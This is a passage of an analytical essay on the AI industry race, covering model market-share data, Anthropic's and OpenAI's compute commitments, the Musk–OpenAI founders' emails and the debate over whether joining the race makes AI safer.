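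One week is much shorter, but eight releases are a very small sample. Because the records are weekly, a median of one week means that roughly five of the eight came in the same week as a rival's release or the week after. If release dates were random, each would have about a 32% chance of doing so, and at least five of the eight would do so about 7% of the time. But release dates aren't random, since new chips and industry events can lead several companies to release models in the same month. Zhang and colleagues give the figure only for Anthropic, so it's unclear whether its rivals follow it just as closely. Since nobody trains a frontier model in a week, Anthropic may at most have held finished models until a rival released one, or hurried them out afterwards.

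### When the company is safer than its models

A company can stay ahead even when one of its models quickly loses share, as Anthropic did on the OpenRouter marketplace. Its Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of the marketplace's revenue in early 2025. The model lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing its successor, though rivals also released comparable models in those weeks. Anthropic still had the highest revenue of any developer in 106 of 116 weeks, because it kept replacing its models.

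A company carries its data, methods and research staff from one model to the next. Zhang and colleagues found that after a release put a developer well ahead, its lead over the other top developers shrank from 0.51 standard deviations to 0.33 in six months and 0.20 in a year. That is fast for most industries, but several times slower than the collapse of a single model. A rival's launch seriously damages the model it beats, but the company can recover if its next model is good. Its leaders therefore have more reason to fear having nothing new to release than being beaten by one launch.

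OpenRouter also represents the part of the market most willing to switch models. Its customers chose a service that makes switching easy, and large firms with negotiated contracts don't buy there. Zhang and colleagues expect those firms to switch more slowly, since they have to test a new model and rebuild software around it. The marketplace leaves out chatbots such as ChatGPT, where the developer usually moves everyone to its newest model. People may stay with a chatbot out of habit even when a competitor's model is better, but this study can't measure how many do.

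A company can also lose market share and still earn more each year if its market grows fast enough. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so a model still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than it had after its launch. Total revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew more slowly. If OpenRouter's revenue had grown only as fast as theirs, the model's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

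A company that has already fallen behind may try harder or give up, depending on how hard it is to catch up. In the study's release game, a company can return to the front for the same fixed cost however far it has dropped, so it always comes back. In a version of the model where companies invest continuously instead of releasing in steps, catching up quickly is expensive, so a company that is 0.3 standard deviations behind invests almost nothing, while one that is equally far ahead keeps up with the frontier.

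Companies that fell behind have mostly kept going. Google and Meta, for example, stayed in the race in 2026 while they trailed Anthropic and OpenAI. Perhaps catching up is less expensive than pessimists assume. The companies may be after something that current sales don't measure, such as a much larger prize later, or their leaders may simply hate to lose. The sales data can't distinguish between these explanations.

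### Spending that doesn't shrink with market share

A company that slipped from 27% to 14% of a market that tripled in size would still earn more than before, but the increase would help little if the company had promised to spend even more. Anthropic had to disclose its spending commitments in a prospectus before it sold shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that these totaled about $895.4 billion, most of it for computing power and infrastructure. An amendment on November 10 raised the figure to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

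Of that sum, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at the same rate, which is slightly less than those payments. It expects to pay $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. With $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, Anthropic is in no immediate danger, but it can make these payments only if revenue keeps growing or investors put in more money.

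Growth is already less certain. Nolan reported that Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second, and that an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than long-term supply. It also estimated the effect of discounts and of lower prices on new models at about $600 million.

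Anthropic could get out of some of its $895.4 billion in commitments, because about $213.8 billion depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in likely computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

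OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so the best comparison comes from a small tracker of signed computing contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730.4 billion in contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. These totals take contracts at face value and include optional amounts up to their caps. The tracker classed $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft that require Anthropic to pay a minimum even for computing power it doesn't use. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms.

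OpenAI's plans have grown too. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, the company gave investors a computing budget of $600 billion in February, and a July presentation put it at $856 billion. These are projections, which OpenAI can revise more easily than contracts. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), citing people familiar with the company's finances, reported that OpenAI was on track to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

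Google and Meta also spend heavily, but they are much less exposed to fixed bills. AIStockWire listed $65.2 billion of signed contracts for Meta, and Google was not among the four largest buyers. Both own large data centres, so most of their spending appears as capital investment instead. Zhang and colleagues cite plans by Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company to invest a total of about $325 billion in 2025, and forecasts of more than $500 billion for 2026. Google and Meta can pay from profitable advertising businesses and can postpone data centres they haven't begun. Google also receives money from Anthropic, its competitor. If fixed bills were the main reason companies can't slow down, Google and Meta should find it much easier to slow down than OpenAI and Anthropic do.

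The contracts hurt a company that runs short of revenue, but not necessarily one that is cautious. A company can use the chips it has paid for to serve customers or do safety research instead of training a bigger model. But if its existing models lose half their share in a few months, a long gap between releases will soon leave it short of revenue.

The leaders also chose these obligations. OpenAI raised its spending plans in July to give its models an edge in a fierce contest for computing power, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). Anthropic had an ordinary commercial reason to sign long contracts, since they are cheaper than buying at short notice. Whatever the motive, the next chief executive inherits the obligations, so one leader's fear of running short of computing power can create a structural incentive that remains after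 that leader has left.

Investors add to the pressure by paying for growth in advance. Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, and analysts told Shao (2026), in *Anthropic's third quarter results*, that even at a lower price a lot would have to go right for buyers of its shares to beat the market. If it doesn't, those buyers can't easily replace the management, because a special class of share lets the founders run the company more or less indefinitely, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Russell's description of investors removing a chief executive who slows down therefore doesn't fit Anthropic well. Investors' influence there comes from the company's need for more capital, and from employees and executives whose wealth depends on the share price.

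In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus told investors that the company would lose to its rivals unless it could "close the loop", meaning use AI to build better AI, and that it would not slow down on its own. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the prospectus also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These statements carry more weight than an interview because companies can be sued for misleading investors. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages lawyers to list every conceivable danger, so a prospectus is a poor guide to what executives actually fear. It can still constrain them, because shareholders who bought on the understanding that the company must automate AI research to survive have grounds to object if it holds back.

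## The view that personal fear and distrust drive the race

The psychological view holds that fear led a few people to found rival AI companies. They distrusted Google, and later one another, and wanted to stop someone else from controlling a very powerful technology. Each new company gave the others one more rival to fear, so the founders helped create the race they had hoped to avoid. The market pressures on AI companies today cannot explain why OpenAI's founders started it, because the project had no customers, investors or computing contracts when Altman proposed it in May 2015.

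This view has better evidence than most claims about motive, because a lawsuit made many of the founders' private messages public.

### How the messages came out

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit purpose for which he had given money. His lawyers filed old emails with the court, and OpenAI published others on its blog to tell its side. The online collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* presents both sets in order. Opening statements began in Oakland, California, on April 28, 2026. On May 18, a nine-member advisory jury decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, according to Fortune (2026), so the verdict does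 not establish anyone's motives.

GeekWire, whose reporters went through more than 200 of the documents, called Musk's exhibits a partial record selected to support his claims. For example, Musk's side quoted a November 2017 note from Brockman's private journal, in which Brockman concluded that he and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, "truly want" a for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers complained that Musk's side had cherry-picked from hundreds of pages of personal reflection, according to The Next Web. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI printed the surrounding notes, where Sutskever also said he could be happy with a nonprofit. The longer extracts include a line about Musk that doesn't help OpenAI, "the true answer is that we want him out", but OpenAI's blog posts are also one party's selection.

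The record from the case is incomplete. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he would rather not discuss fundraising or hardware by email. Because the case was about OpenAI, it also produced far more messages from OpenAI's founders and from Microsoft, its biggest early investor, than from Google, Anthropic or Meta, so it shows how Musk felt about Hassabis in 2016 but not how Hassabis felt about him.

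### "Someone other than Google"

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project" for AI at Y Combinator, the startup investment firm he then ran. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the court exhibit, along with Musk's reply that it was "probably worth a conversation".

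Altman didn't explain what was wrong with Google, and he was asking Musk, a very rich man, for help, so the email may have been partly a sales pitch. There is better evidence of fear in Musk, who was paying. He testified that Google's cofounder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Musk was recalling this a decade later, but he expressed just as much alarm in emails at the time. In February 2016 he told Brockman that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

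These worries led to spending. Musk insisted that OpenAI announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid sounding hopeless next to Google and Facebook. On launch day in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and he proposed raising everyone's pay. Brockman later wrote that each member of the founding team had received another $100,000 a year. Musk wrote his message about mental stress in reply to a question about salaries, and he recommended raising them.

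Also in 2016, Musk told Sutskever in an email that "they are playing the Super Bowl and we are playing the Puppy Bowl", a television show in which puppies play on a miniature football field. "They" probably refers to DeepMind. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes the email, in which Musk added that OpenAI had to "step up our game dramatically". Musk fears humiliation here and does not mention safety. The email is hard to tie to any one decision, but it fits what he was approving at the time, which was higher pay and, by mid-2017, enough computing power that a shortage would no longer hold OpenAI back.

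Musk mainly feared that DeepMind's AI would work and leave the wrong person in charge, not that it would malfunction. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, this fear corresponds to an enmity close to 1, the level at which teams cut safety the most.

In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing OpenAI's research for anyone to use might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk answered "Yup". Competition for researchers was affecting a decision about safety before OpenAI had a product.

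### One man's control

By the summer of 2017, the founders agreed that OpenAI needed far more computing power than donations were likely to buy, and they began negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. They could not agree on who would control it. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, be chief executive and have control at the start.

On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most work better than people.) They shared Musk's concern that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, so they thought it foolish to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator. They also did not understand why Altman cared so much about the title of chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

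Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. The negotiations collapsed, and OpenAI remained a nonprofit for another year and a half. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, reported that Altman had also lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and wanted ten days away to think.

This episode is the strongest evidence for the psychological view. The four men feared the same rival and agreed they needed a company to raise money. They broke up because none of them would trust another with control, and no investor or customer forced them to split.

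Wanting to keep power from someone else can be hard to tell apart from wanting it for oneself. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Altman testified in 2026 that he was "extremely uncomfortable" with Musk's demand for total control, and that Musk had suggested it might pass to his children if he died. Altman also wanted to be chief executive, and he got the job after what ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* called a power struggle. Musk's proposal was less absolute than "dictatorship" suggests. A week before the split, he had written that his initial control would "change quickly" and that he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of making money in two or three years had influenced their decisions.

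### Musk's departure

On January 31, 2018, Musk received a chart of research papers submitted to a leading conference, with Google far ahead of everyone. Within the hour he told the other founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". The next day he forwarded an argument that only the revenue of Tesla, his car company, could fund AI on Google's scale. It came from Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla. The others did not want to join Tesla. Musk resigned from the board in February and said he would develop AGI at Tesla instead.

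Two people who heard Musk speak to OpenAI's staff testified about what he said. Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, recalled that Musk wanted to build AGI "very fast because he was very worried" that someone else would misuse it. Achiam told Musk this was reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Brockman testified that Musk said he would not work on safety because catching up mattered most, and that safety work had no purpose "if the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not".

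If Achiam and Brockman remembered correctly, this is the clearest case in the record of fear making a leader give up on safety. But they were speaking on behalf of OpenAI, which Musk was suing, about a meeting eight years earlier. Both also had a stake in the company; Achiam's was worth more than $50 million, and Brockman's was far larger.

Brockman had written to Musk in January 2018, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." That April, OpenAI's remaining leaders published a charter promising to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Musk read the draft and replied "Sounds fine". However, OpenAI decides which projects count as value-aligned, so its leaders would never have to keep the promise if they distrusted every rival.

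Distrust could make even an offer of cooperation look hostile. In the same January email, Brockman wrote that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an organisation for cooperation across the industry, "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

### Microsoft's fear of losing business

Microsoft's executives also wrote anxious emails, but these were about losing business. Hours after OpenAI's launch in 2015, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, noticed that Amazon's cloud division was a donor and asked his staff whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part. The next year Microsoft won OpenAI as a customer from Amazon by offering cheap computing power.

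In August 2017 Altman asked for much more, worth about $300 million at list prices, according to Windows Central. The head of Microsoft's cloud service called the cost a "non-starter". Microsoft refused, and OpenAI took the project to Google, the company OpenAI's founders had set out to beat. Microsoft's executives kept discussing OpenAI until January 2018. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, worried that it might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticise Microsoft on the way out, but he doubted that preventing this was worth the price.

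Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) concluded from this thread that Microsoft wanted to keep OpenAI away from Amazon. It did, but not enough to pay what OpenAI was asking. Concern about Google changed Nadella's mind. In June 2019 Scott wrote to him and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's. The email first became public in the antitrust case against Google, and Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, described an anxious exchange at the top of the company. Nadella forwarded Scott's email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. A month later Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment.

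This message links a fear to a decision more directly than any other in the case, because the person making the decision gave the reason at the time, in private, to the colleague who had to find the money. But Scott and Nadella were worried about their company, which was part of their jobs. That worry could also lead to different responses. According to Nadella's testimony, Gates had the same information and wanted Microsoft to build its own AI.

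When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, Nadella again worried about losing people to competitors. Within about a day, Microsoft had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary to take in OpenAI's staff, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Nadella later testified that the "worst outcome" would have been for the staff to join the competition.

### How OpenAI's quarrels produced Anthropic and xAI

After Achiam clashed with Musk, his colleague Dario Amodei gave him a golden trophy shaped like a jackass, with an inscription urging him never to stop being a jackass for safety. Three years later, Amodei had left to start Anthropic.

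The founders' emails do not cover that split, so the evidence comes mainly from what people said afterwards. Amodei has described the years since as a side-by-side experiment, which suggests that he was unwilling to leave the technology to OpenAI's leaders. He may have distrusted them, but he may instead have disagreed with them about research or wanted to be in charge. At the trial, former OpenAI directors testified that Altman had not been truthful with them, and Altman denied trying to deceive anyone. Their testimony is about the years after Anthropic's founding, so it does not show why Amodei left.

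Musk's break with OpenAI turned into open hostility more slowly. In October 2022 he texted Altman that the company's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch", because he had provided most of its early funding. He founded xAI the following March, according to a timeline by OpenAI (2024), and sued OpenAI a year later. OpenAI says the lawsuit was meant to hold back a competitor, and Altman attributed Musk's criticism to "jealousy". Musk says OpenAI's leaders looted a charity. His concern about profit-seeking companies controlling AI did not stop him from starting another one, and under cross-examination he agreed that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk and that xAI has the same problem.

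This history fits the psychological view well. Fear of Google helped produce OpenAI, and quarrels inside OpenAI helped produce two more competitors. According to PC Gamer, Musk said in a deposition that hiring Sutskever away from Google ended his friendship with Page. The break also removed a personal link between two people who disagreed about AI safety.

But these leaders can set aside their hostility when they have something to gain. Musk and Zuckerberg had been rivals for a decade when Musk messaged Zuckerberg in February 2025, asking him to join a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026, Anthropic arranged to use computing power from Musk's company SpaceX, even though the two companies sell competing models.

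### Should agreement be easy?

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all said that AI could be catastrophic. One argument for the psychological view is that they should therefore find it easy to agree on a pause. Unlike most people, they can influence the arms race, because they help to run it. They are rich, clever and well connected, and they could meet next week and hire experts to work out how to verify compliance. They would still need the cooperation of others, including China's government, but they are better placed than almost anyone to seek it. If they have not agreed, the argument goes, the obstacle must be that they do not trust one another.

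The assurance game supports part of this view. With two companies and the payoffs used earlier, a leader should slow down if the chance that the rival will also slow is above 2/3. If there are four companies with the same payoffs, and one company racing is enough to spoil the pause, each leader needs a chance above 2/3 that all three rivals will slow. If each rival slows independently with probability p, then p³ must exceed 2/3, so p must be above 87%. If Meta has to join too, the threshold rises to 90%. A little distrust is therefore enough to wreck an agreement that everyone would prefer. But the difficulty comes from the number of companies as well as the leaders' feelings, and even people on fairly good terms might not trust one another that much.

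Altman and Musk started OpenAI together because they shared a fear, but they fell out less than three years later. Both have reason to think that another agreement would end the same way. Hassabis is a champion at Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, but that may not make cooperation easier. A reader commenting on the email archive pointed out that players win the game by betraying their allies at the best moment.

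The argument also assumes that these leaders could deliver what they agreed to. Altman lost his job for several days in 2023. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become its chairman, while Google was struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. A leader whose authority depends on keeping up may not be able to promise a pause. Amodei is better protected because shareholders can't easily replace Anthropic's management, but his company still needs new capital to keep up. The leaders might also fail to agree for reasons other than distrust. Some may not fully believe their own warnings, or may each expect to win.

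### Google's lead was real

The structural reply to the founders' emails is that the figures justified Musk's alarm. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI laboratories at the time, had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, compared with OpenAI's 600. Karpathy put DeepMind's 2016 expenses at about $250 million, excluding computing power, and its parent company's profit at about $20 billion. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million between 2016 and 2020. A calm manager would also have concluded that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to compete. In 2019 Scott, who had no feud with Hassabis or Page, was just as worried about Google's lead.

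However, Google's huge lead does not explain why anyone would try to compete with it, only what that would take. Most investors would have stayed away, and in 2017 Microsoft's executives could not find a business case for giving OpenAI the computing power it wanted. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained that he had provided 70% of the cash donations. He paid when there was no commercial reason to, which suggests that fear, perhaps mixed with ambition, mattered a great deal at the start.

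A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* goes further, arguing that Musk intensified a race in which DeepMind had no real competition. That overstates the case, because large companies were already competing for the same researchers. In early 2016, Brockman reported that Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year. Without OpenAI, it might have taken longer for any of these companies to spend heavily on trying to build AGI, but nobody can know how much longer.

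### From founding to pace

The motive for founding a company does not necessarily determine how fast it moves ten years later. When Musk, perhaps the most alarmed of OpenAI's founders, left in 2018, the company did not slow down. Within eighteen months it had set up a for-profit arm and accepted a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. His departure is an imperfect test of whether fear drove the company's pace, because the founders who stayed were afraid of Google too.

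Since then Google has fallen behind. If fear of Google had been driving OpenAI, it could have slowed down once it was ahead, but instead it has raised its spending plans. Its leaders may have found new rivals to fear, such as Anthropic, Musk or China. Musk was already worried about China in July 2017, when he forwarded an article about its AI plans to Brockman and Sutskever as "another reason to change course". But if there is always another rival to fear, fear and market pressure would lead to the same behaviour, and emails from 2017 cannot be used to tell them apart in 2026.

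One frightened donor could fund much of OpenAI's early work with $38 million. OpenAI's computing contracts are now worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the investors and customers who provide that money expect something in return, whether or not anyone at OpenAI is afraid.

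## The view that leaders race because they think it makes AI safer

Some leaders give a reason for racing that does not depend on fear of losing or pressure from investors. They argue that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, so if careful developers stepped aside, less careful ones would take their place. Altman made an early version of this argument in a 2015 email to Musk, where he doubted that anyone could stop AI and wanted someone other than Google to build it first. In a passage that the forum commenter kouteiheika quotes, Anthropic calls its work "a calculated bet" that safety-focused companies should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless.

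### The race to the top

Amodei has explained this view in the most detail. In November 2026, he wrote that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it, including how carefully they train, test and safeguard their models. Anthropic's founders believed that by building AI carefully, they could make the whole industry safer than it would be without them. Other companies could adopt the safety methods Anthropic published, and would have to match its good practices to compete for talented staff.

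His main example of how this works is recruitment. He says many of the people Anthropic hires choose it because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Amodei admits to "a real tension" between the greater influence a company has when it leads and the way its lead speeds up the whole field. In his September essay, he described Anthropic as seeking a "middle way" between building AI recklessly fast and not building it, which would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

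Hassabis has given similar warnings, but he claims less for his own company. He said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. In 2026 he described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and called for "smart regulation", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). His career shows a difficulty with trying to be a good influence from inside. When he joined Google, he got the company to pledge never to use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* pointed out that the pledge was gone ten years later. TIME also described building AGI as his life's goal, which requires computing power that only a few giant companies have, so he may have had a reason to stay that had little to do with safety.

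### When joining the race makes it safer

The case for joining the race rests on four claims:

- Someone will build powerful AI whether or not this company does.
- The company is safer than whoever would take its place.
- Its presence adds little to the speed of development.
- Other companies copy its good practices.

A made-up example shows how much a careful company can speed up AI before doing more harm than good. Suppose powerful AI would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe if it arrived today, and each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If AI arrives in ten years, the risk will be 50% × 0.9¹⁰, or 17.4%.

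Now a careful company joins the race. Its research and example make each year of safety work more effective, but the extra competition makes AI arrive sooner. The table shows how the risk when AI arrives depends on how much of the remaining risk each year of work now removes.

| AI arrives sooner by | 11% removed a year | 12% removed a year | 15% removed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | 15.6% | 13.9% | 9.8% |
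| 1 year | 17.5% | 15.8% | 11.6% |
| 2 years | 19.7% | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| 3 years | 22.1% | 20.4% | 16.0% |

Joining makes the world safer if the figure is below 17.4%. A company that raises the yearly reduction to 12% can make AI arrive up to about 1.8 years sooner without doing net harm. The limit is just under a year at 11% and about three and a half years at 15%.

The limit shrinks as AI gets closer. If AI were only two years away, a company that raised the reduction to 12% could bring it forward by only about four months before doing more harm than good. Some years of safety work may also be worth more than others. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. If he is right, speeding up AI did little harm in the early years but does much more now.

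Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up the field, but the effect is unlikely to be very small, since its models usually earned the most on the OpenRouter marketplace and rivals had to respond to them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a team also usually makes the other teams less careful.

The example also assumes that AI is coming either way. Suppose instead that if careful companies stayed out, there would be a one-in-five chance of governments stopping AI altogether. The risk from staying out would then be 13.9%, the same as when a company joins, raises the reduction to 12% and costs no time at all. (This counts only the risk. Amodei also gives great weight to cures for disease and other benefits.)

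Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the passage to powerful AI is "both turbulent and inevitable". But in his November essay he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and only the claim that it is infeasible supports the replacement argument. Someone who thinks a pause is undesirable would want to keep building AI even if every rival agreed to stop.

### The same speed for a different reason

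A leader who races for the sake of safety worries about what a rival would do with AI, so this motive is easy to confuse with fear of losing. The two motives should lead to different behavior when a rival becomes more careful. A leader who mainly fears losing would still want to beat that rival, while one who fears an accident could relax. OpenAI expressed the second attitude in its charter, where it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI.

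In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's *safe* success. Someone who worries only that rivals will be careless should therefore have an enmity near zero and take full precautions. Someone who thinks a rival would use a perfectly safe AI to seize power has high enmity, as Musk did towards DeepMind, and so has a reason to cut precautions. Amodei worries both about carelessness in the industry in general and about authoritarian states using AI to seize power.

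As long as rivals remain careless, a company racing to make AI safer has reason to move at much the same speed as one racing out of fear. If it needs to be at the frontier to have influence, it has to speed up whenever the frontier does. Amodei denies that the race to the top means hurrying to finish a safe AI before a rival finishes a dangerous one. Yet Anthropic commented in the autumn that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes that remark in a list of criticisms of the company. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled this better, and he writes in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully.

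The motives were probably mixed from the start. According to former employees in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were neglecting safety and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei played a part. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said both were more focused on beating each other and global competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, the people involved may not have noticed their focus shifting from safety to competition, because they had a good reason to concentrate on competing if their mission depended on being ahead.

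### Do good practices spread?

Amodei's recruitment story is plausible, but he refers to the practice only as "X" and doesn't say which companies changed what. The candidates also gave their reasons at his request. And a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it.

The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives mixed evidence of a race to the top, in which companies try to outdo one another on safety. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked more with outside testers, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. But xAI dropped from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. The Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral also failed. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify, according to Axios'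 *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The ratings also don't show why OpenAI and Meta improved. Regulators, lawsuits or their own employees could have pushed them, with or without Anthropic's example.

Companies with stricter rules on military work moved towards those with looser ones. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had banned military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed these policies and sought defence partnerships, as xAI and Mistral were already doing. A leader who fears authoritarian states may think that arming democracies makes the world safer, so this isn't a clear case of falling safety standards. But it does show that a restriction can disappear across the industry even when several leading companies start with it.

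The recruitment mechanism seems to work best for practices that are visible and affordable. A company that loses a candidate to Anthropic can hire more safety researchers or publish longer reports. It is much less likely to promise to stop training, because stopping would lose it customers. In February 2026, Anthropic itself dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The race to the top could therefore increase safety work everywhere without slowing anyone down. In the example above, that would increase the yearly reduction in risk but not recover lost time.

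Anthropic's safety record is also disputed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the company has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms such as chatbots' errors. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. So whether Anthropic is safer than its likely replacement depends partly on which harms one considers.

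### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, was once on good terms with Anthropic's leaders. Amodei and three other senior figures at the company signed the center's earlier statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center organised a statement against the company.

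*The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. The signers conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the center also said Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and had lobbied to weaken safety bills.

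The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Campaigners for a pause in AI development signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. A group this mixed probably shares neither a hidden interest nor a single objection. Some want AI development to stop, while others distrust any company that claims the authority to decide who may build it. A few run their own technology companies, including Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI.

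Ten days later, an Anthropic spokesperson repeated to Nolan that the company was trying to show that a business can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, but did not address the individual charges. Amodei had given a fuller defence in October, when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a similar list of complaints. They included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei replied that the computing deals and research spending were ordinary business, accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better, and defended the changes to its safety rules as necessary for flexibility.

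He also listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost. It had supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular, put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed its Mythos model and refused to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Both the charge that Anthropic lobbied against safety bills and the claim that it supported SB 53 can be true, because the charge may concern other bills.

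### Sincere and self-serving belief

Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". He was describing self-deception rather than lying. White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, quotes an essay whose author similarly thinks that Anthropic truly believes its safety justifications, and that this belief leads it to excuse one decision after another.

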